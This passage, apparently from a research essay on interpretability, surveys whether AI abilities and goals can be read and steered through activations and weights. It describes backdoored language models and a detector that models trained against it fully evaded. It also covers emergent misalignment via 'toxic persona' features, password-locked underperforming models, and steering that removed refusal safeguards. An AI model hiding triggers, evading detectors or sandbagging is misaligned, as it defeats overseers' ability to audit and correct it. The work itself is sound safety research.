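Many dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a well-defended network, take a long series of steps. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, one mistake ruins the task, and the steps are independent. Its chance of completing t steps is p^t, and the number of steps it can complete with probability s is about ln(s)/ln(p).

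| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time usually fails a 100-step task, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time usually succeeds. They differ by only nine mistakes in every thousand steps, so a researcher comparing their activations on single steps would be looking for a difference that affects fewer than 1% of them. Small internal differences can therefore produce large differences in capability. Tests of single steps can also miss the difference, since the less reliable model would get a perfect score on 100 separate steps 37% of the time. But an evaluator can measure it by running the whole task many times and counting the successes.

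The independence assumption is a simplification. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named words one at a time and asked for a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Inserting errors into the conversation history led the models to make more mistakes afterwards. A model's reliability at one step therefore depends on what it has already written, so p^t can be too high, though it can also be too low because some models notice and correct their mistakes.

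Written reasoning makes a large difference to how many steps a model can complete. Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, which answered directly, couldn't manage even four steps in one turn, while R1, a version of the same model that reasons in writing first, managed more than 100. Tools can also help. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for simulated 3D worlds in which a chain of events has to unfold correctly. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. The drop was much smaller when the model worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool.

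Part of a model's ability to complete long tasks lies outside any one activation. The model can write down an intermediate result and read it again later, and a compiler can catch an error that the model missed. An auditor can read the written reasoning far more easily than a list of activations, although the text may not faithfully record how the model reached its answer.

Goals seem to have an advantage here. A model that makes ten mistakes per thousand steps can have the same aim as one that makes a single mistake, so a researcher can identify the aim without knowing the error rate. But the advantage shrinks when the researcher wants to predict what the model will do. If an agent has a 99% chance of staying within its authorised scope at each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of staying within scope for 100 steps is only 37%. Knowing the agent's goal wouldn't reveal whether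 its chance at each step is 99% or 99.9%.

### One task, several mechanisms

Even when an ability is in use, researchers may not know what to look for, because different networks can do the same task in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 10 + 3 = 1. Small changes to the network's design or starting weights led the networks to learn different algorithms.

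Some networks used the Clock algorithm, which places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour dial, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock.

Other networks used the Pizza algorithm, which averages the positions of the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies inside the circle in the direction of 15°. Other pairs that add up to 1, such as 11 and 2, have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the dial because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Networks handled this by using several circles at once. A Pizza network got 33% of sums right with only one of its circles and 91% with three.

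*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that these two algorithms are versions of a single one. In both, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the network picks the number that best fits all the sets. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) similarly suggests that the networks compute the same geometric map through different intermediate steps. But probes read intermediate steps, so the low-level differences still matter for probing.

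Researchers also disagree about how language models do ordinary arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix and add them with a version of the Clock algorithm. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) instead attributes the skill to a "bag of heuristics".

Language models also differ in how they do simple word tasks. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested three models with about a billion active parameters (weights in use at once) on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". In Pythia 1B, disabling the heads that attend to the previous word cut accuracy from 90% to about 8%. In OLMo 1B, disabling the same type of head raised accuracy by 6 percentage points, and the heads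 that mattered most were those that attend to the repeated name. The third model relied most on heads that attend to the name it has to produce.

Some apparent differences in models' internals may come from the research methods. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that accounts for most of a model's performance on a task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, varying how common the words were. The circuits looked different, but those found with rare words also worked on common ones, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the performance. The search procedure had picked different subsets of the same mechanism. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found a related problem in a tiny network that computes "one or the other but not both". Several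 circuits and several algorithms all passed the usual tests.

This objection has less force against *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested every possible set of hidden units in 30 small networks instead of relying on a search. All 30 networks did their task perfectly, but the smallest set carrying the relevant information had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The paper also found that language models differing only in their random starting point needed either two or three attention heads for the name task.

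If a model lacks the mechanism that another model uses for a task, researchers can't conclude that it lacks the ability. Even a single model may use more than one mechanism for a task. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits for one version of a task often fail on another version in the same model. Researchers can still study a particular model directly. A study by He and colleagues confirmed 220 of 223 claims about circuits in language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters by intervening on the models as they ran. These experiments concerned tasks, so they don't show whether goals vary as much from one model to another.

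### What the weights can add

In the trigger example, subtracting the second network's weights from the first's leaves a 10 on the trigger input and zeros everywhere else, so the difference identifies the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) applies the same idea to small language models. Some had a backdoor, meaning that a hidden phrase switched on bad behaviour, in this case agreeing with a user's wrong answer. The method compares a suspect model's weights with those of the model it came from and ranks every word or word fragment in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight changes act on it.

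The raw ranking is nearly useless because unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same model produce similar rankings. Khilar looks for fragments that score unusually high compared with those fine-tunes. For the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", the top candidate out of 49,152 was "ledger". The method ranked part of the true trigger first in all 14 ordinary cases, without running the suspect model. The weights revealed a trigger that activations on ordinary prompts might not, though it was the trigger for a tendency rather than a skill.

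Khilar's method detects a sign of the trigger, not the mechanism behind it. Restoring all the weights the method examines to their original values left the backdoor working 97% of the time. An attacker who knows the method can also defeat it. When Khilar trained eight models to keep the score it relies on low, the method missed the trigger in all of them, and the backdoors still worked perfectly.

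A trigger that is hard to find in the weights may be easy to see in activations once it appears in the prompt. *LLM Forensics* (2026) planted phrases that made models switch from English to French or German, and sparse-autoencoder features separated prompts containing those phrases from others almost perfectly. But some of those features only detected the phrase and didn't control the switch.

An ability that a bare model isn't using must still be stored in its weights. But it is hard to work out what the weights imply without trying every input, and sometimes it may be impossible in practice. Khilar summarises proofs that somebody who deliberately constructs a network's weights can hide a trigger from any auditor with realistic computing power, and in some networks from any auditor at all. Activations on ordinary prompts wouldn't reveal the trigger either. The proofs don't cover backdoors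 that come from training on poisoned data, like those in Khilar's models.

Tools such as Codex CLI are not part of a model's weights or activations, so an auditor with full access to both would still need to know which tools the model will have.

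## What has been read about abilities?

An ability that the input doesn't call on may leave no trace in a model's activations. When the input does call on an ability, researchers have predicted, before a model wrote a word, whether it would answer a question correctly, worked out the whole procedure a small network uses to add, and improved models' reasoning by adding directions to their activations.

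These results support three different claims about what a model can do:

- It will succeed on this input (a success claim).
- It contains this mechanism (a mechanism claim).
- It could do this if well elicited (an elicitation claim).

One of these claims can be true of a model when another is false. For example, a model that has memorised the answer to a sum can get that sum right without containing a mechanism for addition, and a model that has the mechanism may still fail because the prompt is confusing. An evaluator worried about misuse cares most about elicitation claims, because a criminal can try many prompts and needs only one to work.

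### Predicting success before the answer

In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's activations predict if it will answer a question correctly. They used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, recording each model's activations at the end of a question, before it wrote anything, and then grading its answer. They took the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers as a direction, and scored each new question by projecting its activations onto that direction.

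Researchers usually grade such scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly chosen question the model got right has a higher score than a randomly chosen one it got wrong. The AUROC is how often the bet wins, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is a perfect ranking.

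Suppose a model gets three questions right, with probe scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong, with scores of 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing each question it got right with each one it got wrong makes six pairs. The question it got right has the higher score in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe with a high AUROC can still be far off about the actual chance of success.

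Cencerrado and colleagues found their direction using trivia questions, then tested it on other subjects. They compared it with two alternatives. One was a classifier that had access only to a numerical summary of the question's text, made by a separate model. The other was to ask the model how confident it was. These are the AUROCs for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B:

| Test questions | Direction | Text-only classifier | Stated confidence |
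|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| GSM8K (school maths word problems) | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

On trivia, the text-only classifier beat the direction in the other five models. But when the subject changed to cities and birth years, the direction did better in all six models, which suggests that the classifier had learned quirks of the trivia questions.

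On GSM8K the direction was close to useless, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.60 across the six models. Directions trained on GSM8K itself predicted success there reasonably well, so the activations did contain some information about success on word problems. But the directions from the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to one another, so there doesn't seem to be a single direction that predicts success in every subject.

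The trivia direction partly detects whether the model will attempt the question at all, so a low score may just mean that the model won't try. Some models answered "I don't know" to some questions, which Cencerrado and colleagues marked as wrong, and those questions had the lowest scores of all.

### When the model reasons first

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on maths and coding problems, again using activations from before the model wrote anything. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.84 when the model gave a single answer to each maths problem, compared with 0.64 for a classifier using only the words in the problem and 0.61 for one using only its length. The probes' advantage was smaller on coding problems. A probe on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B reached 0.91, but the classifier using only the words reached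 0.86, and for one of the other coding models it did slightly better than the probe.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B has three settings for how long it reasons before answering. Lugoloobi and colleagues had it answer each maths problem five times, took the most common answer, and tried to predict whether that answer would be right. They also trained a nonlinear probe, a small network that can combine activations in ways a single direction can't.

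| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 87% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

As the model got better at the problems, the linear probe got worse at predicting which ones it would solve. The nonlinear probe's 0.76 at high effort suggests that the information is still there, but in a form that a linear probe can't read as well. However, the nonlinear probe did much worse than the linear one at high effort when predicting the model's success rate instead of whether a single answer was right (a correlation of 0.11 against 0.40). The high-effort results are also imprecise, because the model failed on only 8% of problems, which leaves few failures to learn from, and one of the three test sets had just 30 questions.

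One would expect a weaker signal if success depends on reasoning the model hasn't written yet, but some answers depend on it less. Sarfati and colleagues found that models trained to forecast world events had largely fixed their forecasts before the reasoning began. Stopping early on questions where the model had already settled on an answer cut the text it generated by 30–47%, with no loss of accuracy.

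Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained a success probe for each of five models or settings, then sent each problem to the model or setting with the best balance of predicted success and cost. On the MATH benchmark of competition problems, this matched the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high effort and cost about 70% less. They didn't test whether a probe trained on maths works on code.

### Ability or difficulty?

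A success probe may only be recognising easy questions. Suppose a model's chance of success follows the S-shaped curve from the arithmetic example, with π as the question's difficulty and θ as the model's ability. For a single model, only π varies between questions, so ranking them from easiest to hardest would give the best possible AUROC without any information about θ. A stronger model would have a higher θ but the same ranking. A probe can pick up something specific to the model only if the model's ability is uneven, for instance if it knows one footballer's birth year but not another's.

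Lugoloobi and colleagues dealt with part of this problem. They used problems from a maths competition for secondary school students, each with a difficulty rating based on how the students had done. Their probes for success predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than those ratings did, so the probes weren't just detecting what people find hard. But they could still have been detecting what is hard for language models in general.

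In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on one model's activations to predict another model's success. They used three models of similar size, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Over whole test sets, the other models' activations predicted a model's success about as well as the model's own activations did. One reason is that any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions.

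The researchers then looked only at the questions on which two models differed. On factual questions, a model's own activations were slightly better in all nine comparisons. They closed about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score, so if the outside probe had an AUROC of 0.50, a probe on the model's own activations would have about 0.525. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, as one would expect if the model were retrieving a memory. In maths, a model's own activations had no advantage.

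*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found something similar by fine-tuning two larger models to predict whether answers to multiple-choice questions were correct. Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's results better than Llama3-70B itself did, so knowing the subject mattered more than being the model that gave the answers.

Cencerrado and colleagues take the fact that their direction transfers to new subjects as evidence that its signal comes from the model's own internal state. But they compared it with a summary of the question's text, and Ashuach and colleagues' results suggest that another language model's activations would have been a stronger baseline. Together, these studies suggest that success probes mostly detect how difficult a question is and, to a small extent, which facts a particular model has stored.

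Such probes support success claims, since a forecast can be accurate whatever it is based on. They offer little support for elicitation claims, because researchers train them on how the model actually performed. If someone trained a success probe on one of Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models without using the password, the model would fail most of the hard questions, and the probe would learn to predict failure on problems the model could solve with the password.

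### One skill traced from end to end

To support a claim about mechanism, researchers have to find out how a model gets its answer. The classic example is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which explains how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers modulo 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours instead of 12, so that 100 + 20 = 7. The network adds angles on a circle, a method later papers call the Clock algorithm.

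The steps are easier to follow on the 12-hour dial, again with 10 + 3:

1. The network converts each number into a position on the circle, given by the cosine and sine of its angle. The number 10 is at 300°, which is (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90°, which is (0, 1).
2. The middle of the network multiplies these values together and combines the products, using the rules for the cosine and sine of a sum. The new cosine is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87. The new sine is −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. That is the position of 30°, or 1 o'clock.
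3. The last part of the network gives each possible answer c a score, the cosine of the angle between c and this position. The number 1 scores 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.
4. The network does all this on several circles at once and adds up the scores.

Step 4 is needed because on a single circle the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours. Suppose a second circle places each number 150° further round than the last, instead of 30°. The right answer, 1, scores 1 on this circle too, but 2 scores −0.87, so their totals are 2 and 0. The best wrong answers are now 3 and 11, with totals of 1, so the right answer's lead has grown from 0.13 to 1.

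The real network used five circles. Each number is further round the circle than the last by 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a turn, depending on the circle. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the next number up would score about −2.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by intervening on the network. Each of the five circles has a cosine direction and a sine direction in the middle layer's activations, for ten directions in total. When the researchers kept only those ten, the network's error fell by half, and when they removed only those ten, it did worse than random guessing. The formula in step 3 also accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores over all 12,769 possible sums. This skill is therefore legible in all three senses, because researchers can decode the circles, the network uses them, and the account predicts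 what the network will do on sums outside its training data.

The same study traced an ability forming before it showed in behaviour. The network trained on 30% of the sums and had memorised them after about 1,400 passes through the data. It did badly on the other sums until about 9,400 passes, then improved sharply. The circles had been taking shape between those two points, while its test results stayed flat. But the researchers knew which circles to look for only because they had already studied the finished network, and they had no general way to predict when the sharp improvement would come.

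A skill may also look unreadable because it is being analysed in the wrong terms. Until recently, networks that had learned modular multiplication seemed to use a messier method than those that had learned modular addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the mess came from analysing multiplication with a tool suited to addition. The networks turn multiplication into addition by using exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives their product as 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 2 × 6 = 12, which leaves 5 after dividing by 7. When analysed by exponent, the network's numbers form a simple pattern.

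### How far tracing has got in large models

Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more and larger circuits. Two years later, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. They trained a more readable stand-in for the model, in which 30 million features replace the neurons. For a given prompt, they then drew an attribution graph, which maps how the features influenced one another on the way to the answer.

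In one case, the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model did use the intermediate step of identifying the state, though a shortcut operated alongside it.

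A graph like this shows how the model handled one prompt. It is evidence that the model has a two-step mechanism for this question, but not that the model can combine two facts whenever a task requires it. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

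Much of the work is sorting features into meaningful groups, and by 2026 researchers had begun to automate this. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave a language model descriptions of the features and asked it to group them. The model found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. They also had it annotate 1,000 graphs made from Wikipedia text, and used another model call to select those worth a person's time. *ADAG* (2026) describes a pipeline that automates the whole process, from tracing a circuit to describing its parts.

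These tools make it practical to examine many more prompts. But in the capitals test, the researchers already knew which step to look for. An auditor checking whether a model can design a cyberattack wouldn't know which intermediate steps to expect, and would have to understand how thousands of them work together.

### Switching reasoning on

A direction can sometimes bring out an ability even when nobody has traced how it works. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with "thinking" models, which are trained further to reason at length before answering. They wanted to know whether the further training adds new skills or teaches a model when to use skills it already has.

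The researchers first collected more than 430,000 sentences of written reasoning, which included steps such as checking a result, setting a subgoal, or going back to try another approach. They used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences into types. For each type, they trained a steering vector that made the base model more likely to write sentences of that type. They also trained one general vector to capture what the reasoning texts had in common.

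Then they combined the two models. The base model wrote the solution while the thinking model followed along, and the thinking model's activations determined which steering vector to add at each point. These are the results on MATH500, a set of competition problems:

| Base model | Thinking model | Base | Steered | Thinking | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |
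| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.1% | 74.6% | 85.7% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3.5% |

The last column is the improvement from steering divided by the thinking model's lead. In the top row, that is (84.4 − 63.4)/(86.4 − 63.4) = 21/23, or 91%. In that row, steering affected only 12% of the tokens (words or parts of words). QwQ-32B learned to reason by reinforcement learning, while the other four thinking models learned by imitating the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. The same base model scored 63.4% in one comparison and 59.4% in another, so differences of a few points don't mean much.

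Venhoff and colleagues also tested which parts of their method mattered. With only the general vector, which pushes the model towards writing like one that reasons, Qwen2.5-32B scored 76.8%. This closed 13.4 points, more than half, of its 23-point gap with QwQ-32B. Adding random vectors, or the right vectors at random times, gave about the same result (77.2% and 77.8%). Adding the specific vectors at the right moments raised the score by roughly another 7 points.

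This is good evidence for an elicitation claim about the larger base models, since fifteen or so directions hold far too little information to teach a model competition maths. It also weakens C4, the premise that probes and steering handle only a few directions at a time, because a few directions may be enough to bring out an ability even if the computation behind it is spread across the whole network. Finding those directions would show that the base model can reason well, but not how it does so.

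How much of the result reflects the base model's own ability is debatable. The thinking model determined which kind of step came next, and the method also tried several steering strengths and kept whichever next token the thinking model rated most likely. Choosing the right step is a large part of being good at maths. A student who can carry out every technique but needs a tutor to name the next one wouldn't pass the exam alone. The experiment shows what the base model could do with this kind of help, and an evaluator has to decide whether that counts as suitable conditions.

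A failure to bring out an ability is harder to interpret. Steering raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K from 37.8% to 63.4%, more than half the way to its thinking model's 83.4%. On MATH500, which has harder problems, the gain was less than two points. The base model may lack skills that the harder problems need, or, as Venhoff and colleagues suggest, the steering directions may be less clean in small models.

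## Can goals be found and changed as directions?

Steering can bring out reasoning that a base model doesn't normally show. The argument that goals are readable depends on similar evidence for aims. Researchers must be able to locate a direction (G2) that changes what a model pursues when they add or remove it (G3). There is now a good deal of such evidence. Researchers have redirected a maze-solving network to a new target by editing one number, made an ordinary chatbot malicious and malicious ones ordinary again, and controlled which of two tasks a model chooses. It is less clear that any of the directions they used is a goal.

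### Extracting a direction

Most researchers find a direction by subtracting one average from another, as in the two-number example for refusal. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) takes the difference between the average last-token activations for prompts with a concept and prompts without it.

The subtraction cancels what the two groups of prompts have in common and keeps every difference between them, including differences the researcher never intended. If the flattering replies in a dataset are also longer than the honest ones, the direction for flattery will partly be a direction for length.

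The best direction for reading a concept may not be the best one for changing it. A good classifier gives less weight to parts of the activation that vary a lot for unrelated reasons, while a difference of averages ignores this variation. Suppose the averages differ by (1.2, 1.6), as before, but the second number has four times the variance of the first. If the two numbers vary independently, the best linear classifier divides each difference by its variance, which gives a direction proportional to (1.2, 0.4). The cosine between the two directions is 0.82, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles.

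*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) predicts how well a direction steers, using its cosine with the difference of averages and the size of its side effects. Across 14 directions, the predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.91 or higher in all six combinations of concept and model. But the difference of averages wasn't always the best direction for steering. For sentiment, another direction steered about 1.3 times as strongly in one model and about 1.5 times as strongly in another, with the same side effects.

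### What to compare a steered model with

Pushing a model's activations far enough in any direction will change its behaviour, so the basic control is a random vector of the same size. In *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026), directions meant to change how Qwen2.5-7B trades off one value against another moved a judge's scores by 42.8 points on average, compared with 3.2 for random directions. But some random directions also caused large changes, so one random vector isn't enough of a control.

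Random vectors are also easy to beat, because most of them don't correspond to anything in particular. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, added a harder control: steering with other meaningful directions of the same size. They used function vectors, which average the output of certain attention heads while the prompt demonstrates a task. They compared each vector's effect with the effect of copying in activations from a run with correct demonstrations, at the chosen layer and every later one.

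In a Llama model, the vector for translating English into Spanish produced 82% of that reference effect, and no other direction of the same size produced more than 9%. In a Qwen model, the vector for putting verbs into the past tense produced 54%. A random vector produced 18%, so the result would have passed a control that used only random vectors. But a vector for a different task produced more than 60%, so the effect didn't depend on the task the vector was supposed to represent.

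Researchers also need to test a direction on prompts they didn't use to find it, preferably about other subjects. Cencerrado and colleagues used trivia questions to find a success direction, which also worked for the locations of cities but failed on maths word problems.

Finally, a steered model may show the trait but be useless in other ways. *From Stories to Features* (2026) scores each steered answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expresses the concept, how relevant it is to the prompt and how fluent it is, then takes the harmonic mean of the three scores. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5. An answer that expresses the concept perfectly but scores 0 for fluency gets 0, although its ordinary average might be as high as 1.33. The combined score doesn't measure whether steering has made the model worse at maths or coding, which takes a separate test.

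### Moving the target of a maze solver

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a 3.5-million-parameter network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes headed for it and sometimes for the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between them, it reached the cheese 71% of the time. Three measures of distance predicted its choice with 82% accuracy, and it was more likely to go for nearby cheese.

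About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, each laid out like a map of the maze. In 11 of the grids, high values marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used these grids, the researchers replaced their values with those from another maze. The network's preferred move at the point of decision changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

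They then set one of the 32,768 numbers at that layer to 5.5. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The researchers measured this control as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each move on the direct path to the target. If a path has three moves with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, the result is the cube root of 0.27, or about 0.65. The average over all target squares in small mazes was 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it. The edits became less effective as the target got further from the path to the top-right corner.

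Each of two steering vectors had the expected effect when added or when subtracted, but not both. The researchers made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations in a maze without cheese from those in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it made no difference. Adding a vector for the top-right corner drew the network towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the network away.

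Mini and colleagues describe the grids as goal representations, and the experiment is good evidence that a network can use a movable marker to choose where it goes. But the grids record where the cheese is, and subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. The edits may therefore have changed the network's information about the cheese's location without changing its goal of reaching the cheese.

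### Traits and characters in chatbots

Arditi and colleagues had an early success in chatbots when they found the refusal direction in 2024. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, extend the approach to personality traits such as evil and sycophancy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait, which it uses to automatically obtain two groups of activations, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. Developers can use the vectors to monitor or suppress a trait, for instance when fine-tuning has changed a model's personality in unwanted ways. Later researchers made ten vectors, one for each end of the "Big Five" personality dimensions, and combined them by vector arithmetic.

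Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found directions for whole characters. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on thousands of wrong answers in a single field. A model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

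They searched for the cause in four steps:

1. They ran a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model before and after fine-tuning, using 44 test questions.
2. They picked out 1,000 features whose activity had increased the most.
3. They steered the original model with each of these features and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
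4. They read the texts that activated each of the ten most strongly.

The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm.

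Fine-tuning on bad advice may strengthen the toxic persona feature because a toxic character would give bad advice. When the researchers added only this feature to the original model, the model became better at predicting the wrong answers in the training data.

The feature's activity separated the misaligned models from the others without error. It also rose when just 5% of the training data was bad, although the behavioural test still showed no misalignment. This second result is some evidence for G4. But Wang and colleagues point out that their search was relatively easy, because they already knew what the bad behaviour was, could produce it reliably, and were comparing two versions of a model separated by a short period of training.

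Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and brought misaligned models' rate of such answers back to nearly normal. They searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

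These are large effects on behaviour that matters for safety. But the features seem to represent a kind of character, and a model can write a villain's lines without pursuing the villain's goals. The evidence that the features represent characters comes mostly from how the steered models talk. The toxic persona feature led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts without making it give more wrong answers, whereas one of the sarcasm features did produce wrong answers.

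### Five hundred concepts, and better code

In February 2026, a paper in *Science* applied steering on a much larger scale. According to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, the researchers looked for 512 concepts of five kinds: fears, experts, moods, personas and a liking for particular places. To find the concept of a conspiracy theorist, for example, they used 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 that weren't.

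In *Aggregate and conquer*, an earlier version of the paper, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) find steering vectors with a more complex method than subtracting averages. At each layer, they train a nonlinear classifier to detect the concept. They then calculate which small changes in the activations would alter its prediction most, and use the result to reweight the activations before training the classifier again. After a few rounds, they take the direction that affects the prediction most as the steering vector and add it at every layer.

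UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports that finding and steering a concept took less than a minute on one graphics processor. Steering made models better at some narrow tasks, such as translating code from Python to C++. It also removed safeguards. When the researchers weakened the concept of refusal, a model gave instructions for using cocaine. Strengthening another concept led a model to call the COVID vaccine poisonous.

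The gain in coding weakens the argument that goals are easier to steer than capabilities. If the same technique can strengthen a mood, a fear and the ability to translate code, we can't tell from its success what kind of thing a direction represents.

### Directions for preferences

Preferences are closer to goals than moods or personas are, because they concern which outcomes a model chooses. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, repeatedly gave two open models pairs of tasks and let them pick one from each. They used these choices to score how strongly each model preferred each task, then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the model's activations. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. Leaving a whole topic out of the probe's training lowered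 the correlations only to 0.83 and 0.87.

The researchers then steered Gemma by adding the probe's direction to the activations for the words describing one task and subtracting it from those for the other. Changes of at most 6% of the activations' typical size moved the probability of choosing the first task from about 0.01 to about 0.99, even when one task was harmful and the other wasn't. Random directions of the same size had no effect. As a side effect, the steering could override the model's refusals and make it less likely to point out ethical problems.

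To test whether the probe only recognises pleasant topics, Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play an evil character. Normally the probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below matching harmless ones, but with the evil character it scored them 1.15 points above. A probe trained on a separate model's summary of the same text still scored the harmful tasks lower. So the direction seems to track how the current character values a task.

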